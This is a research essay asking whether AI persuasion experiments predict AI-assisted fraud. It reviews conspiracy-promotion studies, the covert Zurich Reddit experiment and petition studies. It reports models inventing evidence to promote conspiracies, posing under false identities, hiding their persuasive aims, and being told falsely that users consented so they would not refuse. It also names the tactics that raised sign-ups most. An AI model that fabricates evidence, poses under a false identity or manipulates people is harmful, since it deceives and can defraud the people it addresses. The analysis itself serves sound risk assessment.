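A fraudster needs to create a false belief, but the debunking experiments only show that a model can weaken one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the reverse with 3,996 Americans. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (a starting rating between 25 and 75). The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model that argued for or against the theory. The conversation opened with the participant's own description, so the model again responded to that person's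 thinking.

The researchers expressly allowed the model to invent evidence in all four experiments except the third, in which they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, the second and third used ordinary GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. In the table, a claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

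| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

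GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory the researchers told it to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. OpenAI's safeguards on the older GPT-4o had made almost no difference, since the ordinary version complied in 97% of conversations.

Participants didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse information. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose more. They may have liked hearing support for something they already half believed.

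Telling the model to be truthful cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds. Part of that drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory or ended up debunking it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect, because it could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. So fabrication evidently helps, although the model can mislead without it. This differs a little from the British political experiments, where inventing evidence did not make the model more persuasive. A model arguing about housing policy can find plenty of true evidence for either side, but there is little true evidence to support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

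The averages also don't show how far individuals moved. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The model made many people slightly more inclined to believe something false, but it brought fewer people close to certainty.

### How long the change lasts

The debunking effect was unusual in persisting for two months. In the British political experiments, less than half of the effect remained after one month. WashU's *Using AI to fight election misinformation works* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 4,200 registered voters, some of whom read a short AI-written article that prepared them for a false election rumour. The article lowered their confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later.

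Some evidence suggests that debunking also affects later judgements. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life there was a second, and participants who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about it would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive.

Nobody knows whether a false belief created by a model lasts as long. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues could not ethically leave participants misled, so they immediately disclosed the deception and had a second model rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it started. One participant who was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went to 99% after the persuasive conversation and to 10% after the correction.

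Persistence matters very little for a phishing email that succeeds within a minute, but far more for a romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster builds a relationship over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment. The successful corrections are encouraging here, but the participants were corrected immediately, by the people who had arranged the deception. A fraud victim may hear only from a worried relative, while the fraudster keeps answering objections.

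### From a conspiracy theory to a fraud

The case that these gains carry over to fraud has become stronger since 2024. Believers in the original study had to give up something they were confident about, while the target of a fraud has often never considered whether a particular caller or investment is genuine. The participants who heard arguments for conspiracy theories were closer to the fraud target's position, and commercial models moved them by 12 to 23 points. A fraudster can also use the skill of answering a person's specific objections, for example when a target writes that a bank would never ask for a passcode.

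Several models have now done about as well with invented evidence as the debunking model did with the truth. This makes it much harder to argue that the gains won't carry over to fraud because the debunking model was truthful. The remaining objection is that a fraudulent claim can be easier to check. Participants discussed secret plots and old assassinations, which are hard to look into during a ten-minute chat, but someone who doubts a message about their bank account can phone the bank.

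Participants also had time to think and faced no threat, such as a frozen account, if they hesitated, which may be part of why evidence worked. In data from the 2024 study, people who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence changed their minds more, although the researchers asked about this only after the conversation. Success at careful argument is a poor guide to how well an AI would carry out a fraud that depends on haste.

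The most serious objection is that the conversations included no request for money or anything else. The fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues hints at what happens when a belief might have negative consequences. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by only about nine percentage points in each case, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance, even though belief had risen by more than 20 points on the rating scale.

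The researchers suggest that people are more careful with doubtful claims when their reputation is at stake. People are probably at least as careful when handing over money, so the belief ratings probably overstate how many would pay. But a fraudster can counter that caution by making refusal seem riskier than paying.

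## What did the unauthorized Reddit experiment show?

Unlike fraud victims, the participants in all these opinion experiments had agreed to take part in a study. Fraud victims also usually believe that the person writing to them is who they claim to be. One experiment came closer to those conditions. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million members. The users found out in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers, who stayed anonymous, decided not to publish their results.

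A copy of the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), has survived. Its comparison between personalized and generic comments matters more for fraud than how far the models outperformed human commenters, which was the focus of press coverage.

### How the experiment worked

Users of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. If a reply changes the user's view, the user awards it a delta. The researchers measured how often the AI comments earned one.

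Their software handled each new post in the same way:

1. A model discarded the post if answering it required knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned the post to a generic, personalized or community-styled arm.
3. In the personalized arm, a model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament.
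5. One of the researchers' accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In the generic arm, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalized arm, they also received the five guesses about the user. Both arms used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-styled replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

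404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling instructions. The researchers told the model to look for clues such as mentions of retirement or a local sports team. They also told it, falsely, that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about privacy. They presumably did this to keep the model from refusing, and a fraudster could make the same false claim.

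Many of the AI-written comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one written as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, and a third as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive with the help of another language model. Of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, 42.9% contained a first-person claim to some identity, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience.

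The archive doesn't record which experimental group each comment belonged to. The researchers also didn't assign the false identities at random, so nobody can tell whether the lies made the comments more persuasive.

### Personalized against generic

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-styled AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
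| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalized comments did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, a gain of about 7%. That is close to the 5% gain in the British political experiments, but the sample was too small for the agreement to mean much. The analysis covered 478 posts, or about 160 per arm if the arms were equal, so the interval around the difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 percentage points. Using personal data could have reduced the models' deltas by a third or increased them by 70%. The researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points.

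Some press coverage made personalization look more important than the results suggest. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) correctly reports that personalized comments scored far higher than nearly all human ones, but leaves out that the generic comments did almost as well.

The generic arm was also partly personalized. A post on r/ChangeMyView normally gives the user's opinion and the reasons for it, so the models in every arm could respond to that person's own argument. The experiment therefore tested how much five demographic guesses add when a model already has this information. It can't show how much the same guesses would help in a cold email.

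The guesses may often have been wrong as well. The draft gives no figure for their accuracy.

The weak result for the community-styled arm is harder to interpret. Imitating successful comments may be a bad strategy, but the choice of models may also have affected the result, since this arm used only one model and the other two drew on three.

### Were the models really six times as persuasive as people?

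The human figure of 2.7% is an average over direct replies on the forum, including careless ones, while each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized arm had a higher success rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the experts among them, who had already earned many deltas. For the generic arm, the figures were 98% and 96%.

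Speed might have helped the models, because an early reply faces less competition, but the researchers report that the results held up when they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared. They couldn't adjust for the fact that a model can claim to be a trauma counsellor in one thread and a veteran in the next, while a human who tells the truth has only one biography to draw on.

Missing data is a larger problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If users who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones exaggerate the models' success. The published rates imply about 70 deltas. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the models' average falls from about 15% to about 7%. That is still more than double the human rate, which might also fall if researchers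 counted deleted posts the same way.

Other counts differ from the draft's. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while Jaidka and Ahmed found 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. Deletions and comments outside the main analysis may explain some of the gap. Peer reviewers would normally have asked the researchers to explain it, but the paper never reached peer review.

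Nobody verified that the other forum users were human, either. Forum members raised the possibility that some of the posts came from other bots. Human commenters might also have used AI to write their replies, so the human baseline might include AI-written text. If those replies were better than average, the draft understates the models' advantage over unaided people.

### What a delta measures

A delta is a user's public statement that their mind has changed, even partially, so 18% doesn't mean that 18% of users switched sides. In the draft's example, one user gave a delta for "factors that I previously ignored" and could still have held their original opinion.

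In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues examined whether people behave differently after awarding a delta. They compared about 14,000 users who had awarded one with about 15,000 who had posted on the forum without awarding one, and tracked which of 51 social and political communities on Reddit they joined or left over the following year. Overall, users who had awarded a delta were no more likely to join or leave communities, but they were more likely to do so for seven of the 51, most of them satirical. For example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

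This was an observational study, and moving between forums is only one kind of behaviour. A person can change their mind about teachers' pay without wanting to read different forums. But the study gives no reason to treat a delta as a sign that someone is about to act.

The users had also asked for counterarguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 participants, shows that this matters. Some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 percentage point for the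 quiet chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

Reddit users who invite a debate are closer to the second group, even though they didn't know they were debating a machine. Fraud targets are in between, because they haven't asked anyone to persuade them, but a fraudster can bring up the subject of money.

### What unaware users add

Paid participants know they are being watched and have a reason to keep reading. Reddit users were there for their own purposes and could ignore any comment. The models' comments still earned deltas at a high rate, so the unusual setting of paid experiments is probably not the only reason models succeed in them.

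Researchers can hide the use of AI even from people who have consented to a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants talked to either a person or a model without being told which. But people who know they are in a study may suspect that they are talking to a machine. The Zurich researchers report that no forum user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the experiment's comments.

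A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. So the accounts left traces that the platform could detect, even though the comments fooled their readers.

### The ethics dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and offered to announce it to the forum. The Atlantic reported that the moderators asked the researchers to apologize and not to publish, and that the researchers refused. After more than a month of talks, the moderators themselves told the users on 26 April.

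In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also said they had chosen a forum where people ask for opposing arguments and had checked every comment for harm. In replies on Reddit, reported in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they said the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

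The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. They objected to the false identities, especially those of abuse survivors and trauma counsellors, and to the profiling of users without their consent. They also complained that the researchers had moved towards personalization without a new ethics review. As an alternative, they pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators gladly help researchers who ask first.

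The researchers had a point about needing unsuspecting users, because a downloaded copy can't show how such people react. But this doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators, who could have given permission without warning each user. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' authorization and a chance for users to withdraw their data afterwards. She also thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study wasn't low-risk.

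The check for harm also looks weak, since The Decoder describes one comment that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The expected benefit was smaller than the researchers suggested, at least for personalization, because they couldn't have answered that question with their sample.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on reducing political polarization, and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, but the researchers wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. But in its first reply to the moderators, the university described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. It said it had formally warned the lead researcher, but it declined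 to block publication.

Reddit responded more harshly. It banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized, abandoned plans to publish and permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

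The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university as saying that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. At the time of the article, the internal inquiry and Reddit's demands were unresolved, and Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation.

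In May 2025, Reddit announced that it would use outside services to check that some users are human (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*). Although the data remain off limits, the comments are accessible, and Jaidka and Ahmed published their analysis of the comments in June 2026.

### What carries over to fraud

The experiment resembles fraud most in its use of false identities. Posing as a shelter worker invites readers to trust experience that doesn't exist, much as posing as a bank employee does in a scam. The profiling is also relevant, because it needed only public posts and a model. But it produced guesses about age and politics rather than the facts about work and contacts that phishing mostly uses.

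Unlike the usual target of a fraud, a Reddit user had little reason to check the story, because they lost nothing by awarding a delta. The same person might ask for proof if the supposed shelter worker requested a donation. The experiment can't show how many would, because the comments only had to earn a delta.

If the draft's estimate for personal data carried over to phishing, a 10% click rate on a generic email would rise to 10.7% on a personalized one. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the personalized rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 17%.

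## Does changing someone's mind get them to act?

A delta on Reddit and a rating in a survey both record what people say about their own opinions. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how well such statements predict behaviour, and have found, roughly, that changing people's minds usually changes what they do, but by less. In experiments with language models, the models persuaded many people to sign petitions, but the methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures.

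### What people say and what they do

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, but only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92% said no.

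People often cite this as proof that attitudes don't predict behaviour. But Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and was warning that questionnaires measure it badly. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

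The comparison was also loose, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk. But it is a useful warning about fraud, because the businesses did something in person that they said in writing they would refuse to do. Someone who says in a survey that they would never read out a passcode may still read one out to a polite caller.

Later researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 such studies and found that the correlation was typically about 0.15 and rarely above 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One early study found a correlation of 0.02 between students' attitudes to cheating and whether they cheated. Newer studies usually measure attitudes to a specific action, such as exercising regularly, and find stronger correlations. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*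 (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports average correlations with later behaviour of 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions, each across more than 400 studies.

### The intention–behaviour gap

These correlations don't show what happens to behaviour when a persuader changes someone's attitude or intention. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

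The intention–behaviour gap is the difference between what people intend to do and what they do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) attributes it mostly to "inclined abstainers", who intend to act but don't, rather than to people who act without intending to.

The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 probably exaggerates the gap between the effects on intentions and behaviour. Webb and Sheeran selected experiments that had significantly changed intentions, which favours studies that overestimated that change by chance. They didn't select on behaviour, so the 0.36 doesn't have this bias. Another 15 experiments changed intentions by only 0.07 standard deviations but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Some treatments evidently get people to act without changing their stated intentions much, and a survey of intentions would miss that effect.

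The evidence on attitudes is similar. Conner and Norman describe a review of 87 treatments that changed attitudes by 0.47 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.38. But in 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and activity by only 0.15.

People fail to act on their intentions for mundane reasons, such as forgetting, missing the moment, having second thoughts or getting distracted. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also follow through more often when the action is easy. A fraudster who supplies a link and asks for an immediate click removes most of these obstacles, so the gap between intention and action is probably narrower for clicking than for exercising. A large bank transfer takes longer to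 arrange, which leaves more time for second thoughts.

### Do better messages for opinions make better messages for behaviour?

Two older findings suggest that the messages that change opinions or intentions most also produce the most action.

In Webb and Sheeran's review, experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation in the exercise review was 0.50. But these experiments differed in almost everything, including the behaviour, the audience and the effort involved. A long, intensive programme may change both intentions and behaviour more than a leaflet does, so these correlations are weak evidence that, of two scripts of the same length, the one that changes intentions more will also change behaviour more.

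O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, looked more directly at how to choose between messages. He used 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message, and compared how the versions performed on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within the same study. The versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" on all three, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. He concluded that people who design messages can test them on intentions when they can't measure behaviour.

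If that held for language models, opinion experiments would be a decent guide to which methods help fraudsters. But the differences between messages are usually small. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found that the typical difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and that the version that is more persuasive on average can easily be less persuasive the next time. If two versions barely differ in their effects on either opinions or behaviour, the results for both will look similar, even if an opinion test can't identify the more effective version in a particular case.

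### The petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to investigate this question in their petition study, published in April 2026. They recruited 14,779 British adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and ran two experiments. Some people took part in both.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales, then chatted with a model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone then repeated the ratings and was invited to sign.

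People who said they were willing could go to a separate website to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Participants | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
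| Methods | Facts about the issue, facts about the organization, or one of 200 varied prompts | Eight persuasion strategies |
| Actions besides signing | Donating from a bonus of £0.50 to £4, a clicking task that raised money, keeping the money with the organization | Choosing which charity received £0.25 |

The second experiment tested these strategies:

- **Emotional activation:** use vivid images and a sense of injustice.
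- **Implementation intentions:** help the person plan when, where and how to act.
- **Identity labelling:** describe the person as someone who acts on their values.
- **Commitment escalation:** move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge.
- **Anticipated regret:** have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- **Issue information:** give facts and evidence about the cause.
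- **Impact information:** explain what one person's action achieves.
- **Combined:** choose freely among all of the above.

The models were good at getting people to act. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organization about 8p more of their bonus, an increase of 4.9 percentage points in the share donated. They were 11.3 points more likely to keep the money they had raised assigned to the organization instead of switching it to another charity. In the second, the proportion who directed the £0.25 to the organization rose by 6.1 points.

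The clicking task had the weakest result. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money, and those who had talked to a persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. It may be harder to persuade people to do tedious work than to sign a petition, but one task isn't enough to establish this.

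The conversations also changed signing more than opinions, whereas persuasion usually changes opinions more than behavior. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point rise in signing equals at least 0.39 standard deviations. Measuring only support would have made the conversations' effect look modest.

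In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, models that promoted a theory raised people's belief in it more than their willingness to post about it, possibly because signing a petition lets people act on values they already hold, while posting a dubious claim risks their reputation. A model's effect on behaviour can therefore be larger or smaller than its effect on opinion, depending on the action.

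### Facts changed opinions but not signing

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated each method's effect on support for the petition and on signing it, to find out whether the same methods did well on both. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three types of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation could be distinguished from zero.

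The results for factual argument show how this came about. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the varied prompts. But signing rose by about 12 points with the facts and 13 with the varied prompts. In the second, issue information was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, and it collected the fewest signatures:

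| Strategy | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combined | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 |
| Issue information | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between commitment escalation and issue information. The seven alternatives to issue information raised signing by about 20 points on average, roughly four more than issue information did. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of that gap is at most 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, facts did about as well as other prompts in the first experiment, so it seems safer to conclude that facts add little to signing than that they reduce it.

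In the first experiment, conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. In the second experiment, these correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

In the 2025 study of 76,977 people, factual claims seemed to explain much of the persuasion. If facts do little to get people to act, the study may be hard to apply to fraud, and ranking models by how many claims they can make in a chat could be a poor way to judge how dangerous they are.

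### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to do something. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same division, with opinions changing mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand and behaviour changing mainly among those who had.

As a simplified example of how this can produce a correlation near zero, suppose people sign only if their support is at least 6 out of 7. A factual argument that moves opponents from 2 to 3 raises the average rating but produces no signatures. If a model instead gets people already at 6 to sign now rather than later, it collects many signatures without changing the average rating. Opinions still matter in this example, since nobody below 6 signs, but the size of the change in opinion doesn't predict the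 number of signatures.

Supporters had less room to move up the scale, which could have created the difference between them and opponents. The researchers checked for this and found that it didn't explain the difference. The analysis was exploratory, though, so this difference is less certain than the overall effects.

A correlation across conditions also doesn't show what happens within one person. The people whose minds changed most might still have been the most likely to sign, even though the methods that changed minds most didn't collect the most signatures.

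Many frauds are closer to mobilization. Someone who receives a phishing email about an expired password already wants to keep the account, so the email only has to mislead them about who sent it and then prompt them to act.

### How strong is the null result?

A correlation near zero could mean that two effects are unrelated, or that an experiment had too few conditions to detect the relationship. The standard way to check is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

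*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1 / √(*n* − 3),

where *n* is the number of conditions. For the first experiment, *r* = 0.05 gives *z* = 0.050, and 15 conditions give a standard error of 0.289. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of −0.516 to 0.616, which converts back to correlations between −0.47 and 0.55.

| | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
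|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both, averaged | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

These intervals are rough because they treat the conditions as independent, even though several share a model. One of the study's figures is titled as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour "are uncorrelated", but the intervals are too wide to establish this. The data are compatible with no relationship, a moderate negative one, or a positive one of about 0.5, which is what the exercise review found. Only a strong positive relationship looks unlikely, and the 0.57 from Webb and Sheeran's review is just outside the combined interval.

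The eight strategies had similar effects on signing, which makes it harder to detect a relationship between those effects and the effects on support for the petition. All eight raised signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. When real differences are small, random error makes up more of the observed variation and pulls the correlation towards zero.

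In the second experiment, a test for differences between strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7. This suggests that roughly 30% of the variation in signing effects was probably noise, which would reduce a correlation by less than a fifth. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition. If its real differences were similar in size, more than half of the variation was noise, and a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as about 0.3. Neither experiment can therefore give a precise answer, because the first was too noisy and the second tested too few strategies.

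The results on learning are more convincing. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, and an interval calculated the same way has an upper end of about 0.39, far below the correlation of 0.87 between learning and opinions. Even allowing for noise, what people felt they had learned seems to matter less for signing than for opinions.

The combined strategy added almost 50% more signatures than issue information did. That difference would matter to a criminal, even though the 7.5-point range looks small next to the differences in opinion effects.

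O'Keefe's conclusion is hard to reconcile with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite his paper among evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond. His paper covers many more comparisons, but they predate persuasive chatbots. Most of the message variations he studied also probably differed less than a lecture full of facts differs from a request for a pledge. Until someone tests more methods, the petition study is a good reason to distrust opinion rankings, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

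### When one persuader is much better than another

The result was different in a study with a wider gap between persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the model raised it by 21.3p.

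In a companion experiment on political opinions, canvassers from the same firm moved ratings by 6.9 points, and AI models moved them by 12.8. The models' effect was about 1.9 times the canvassers' on opinions and 3.2 times on donations. This is only one comparison, and the canvassers probably usually work by talking rather than typing. But it suggests that opinion results can be used to identify the better persuader when the difference is large, even if they can't be used to rank several prompts for similar models.

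The researchers told the model to explain what a donation would achieve, because the petition study suggested that this kind of information could lead people to act. Yet when participants rated the two kinds of persuader, the model's lead was largest on helping them plan to act, and next largest on drawing them into commitments. The model was rated higher on every measure, so a general feeling of having been convinced may have raised all the ratings.

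When researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. That would limit a charity that hopes for regular gifts, but a fraudster may need only one payment.

### From signatures to fraud

These experiments settle one part of the transfer question by showing that models that can change opinions can also get people to act. The evidence includes thousands of real petition decisions and a donation contest with real money, in which the models did better than experienced professionals.

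The procedure looks a little like phishing, in that people chatted with a model that hid its purpose, then opened a web page and entered their names and email addresses. But the petition was genuine, the request came through a research platform they had reason to trust, and they gave up very little by signing. Most importantly, the people who responded most already agreed with the cause. A fraud victim unknowingly acts against their own interests and would refuse if they knew the truth. Donating a few pence from a bonus isn't comparable, and neither is risking the small stakes in Akbulut and colleagues' investment task.

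The participants were also paid to keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting their attention rather than finding the right technique. A fraudster has the same problem, because most people who receive an unexpected message never reply.

Neither the petition study nor the donation contest compared a model that had personal data with one that didn't. Identity labelling and commitment escalation adapt to what a person says in the chat, but they don't require any data about the person beforehand. If personal data increased the effect on signing by 5%, as it did the effect on opinions, the 19.7-point effect would grow by about one point. A simple comparison with an 80% chance of detecting that increase would need 30,000 to 40,000 people in each group, more than twice as many as took part in the whole petition study.

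Opinion results are least useful for deciding which method is most dangerous. A safety team that tested the eight strategies only on opinions would have ranked issue information among the most concerning, although it was the weakest at getting people to sign. The team could also have dismissed strategies that hardly changed opinions but raised signing by more than 16 points.

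## How does falling for a fraud differ from being persuaded?

People who signed a petition after talking to a model knew what they were signing, whereas a fraud victim is wrong about something basic, often who is making the request. Psychologists who study scams therefore explain compliance mostly through expectations, habits and failures of suspicion, and much less through arguments. If they are right, skill in debate poorly predicts success at many frauds, and personal data may help a fraudster in ways that experiments on changing opinions would not detect.

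### How a phishing message works

Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, uses a definition of phishing from the security researcher Rick Wash. It stresses that the message gets people to do what they would normally refuse to do, and it mentions neither opinions nor reasons. Take someone who ordered shoes on Monday and gets a text about a missed delivery on Wednesday:

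1. The message fits something the person expects, because a parcel really is on its way.
2. The person misjudges who is asking, and takes the text to be from the courier.
3. Suspicion doesn't arise, or something settles it. A redelivery fee seems odd, but it is under £2 and the page has the right logo.
4. An ordinary action follows. The person types in their card number, as they do most weeks.

The victim's only new belief is a false one about who sent a message and whether a fee is owed, and they may never have consciously considered it. Surveys of their opinions before and after the fraud would show no change.

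A debater succeeds by giving reasons, which people can weigh because they know someone is making a case. Telling them this does little to weaken the persuasion, as the conspiracy-belief experiments showed with participants who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Phishing depends on the target not knowing what is going on, so a similar warning on the delivery text ("this message is not from your courier") would presumably stop almost everyone from falling for it.

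### Habit and suspicion

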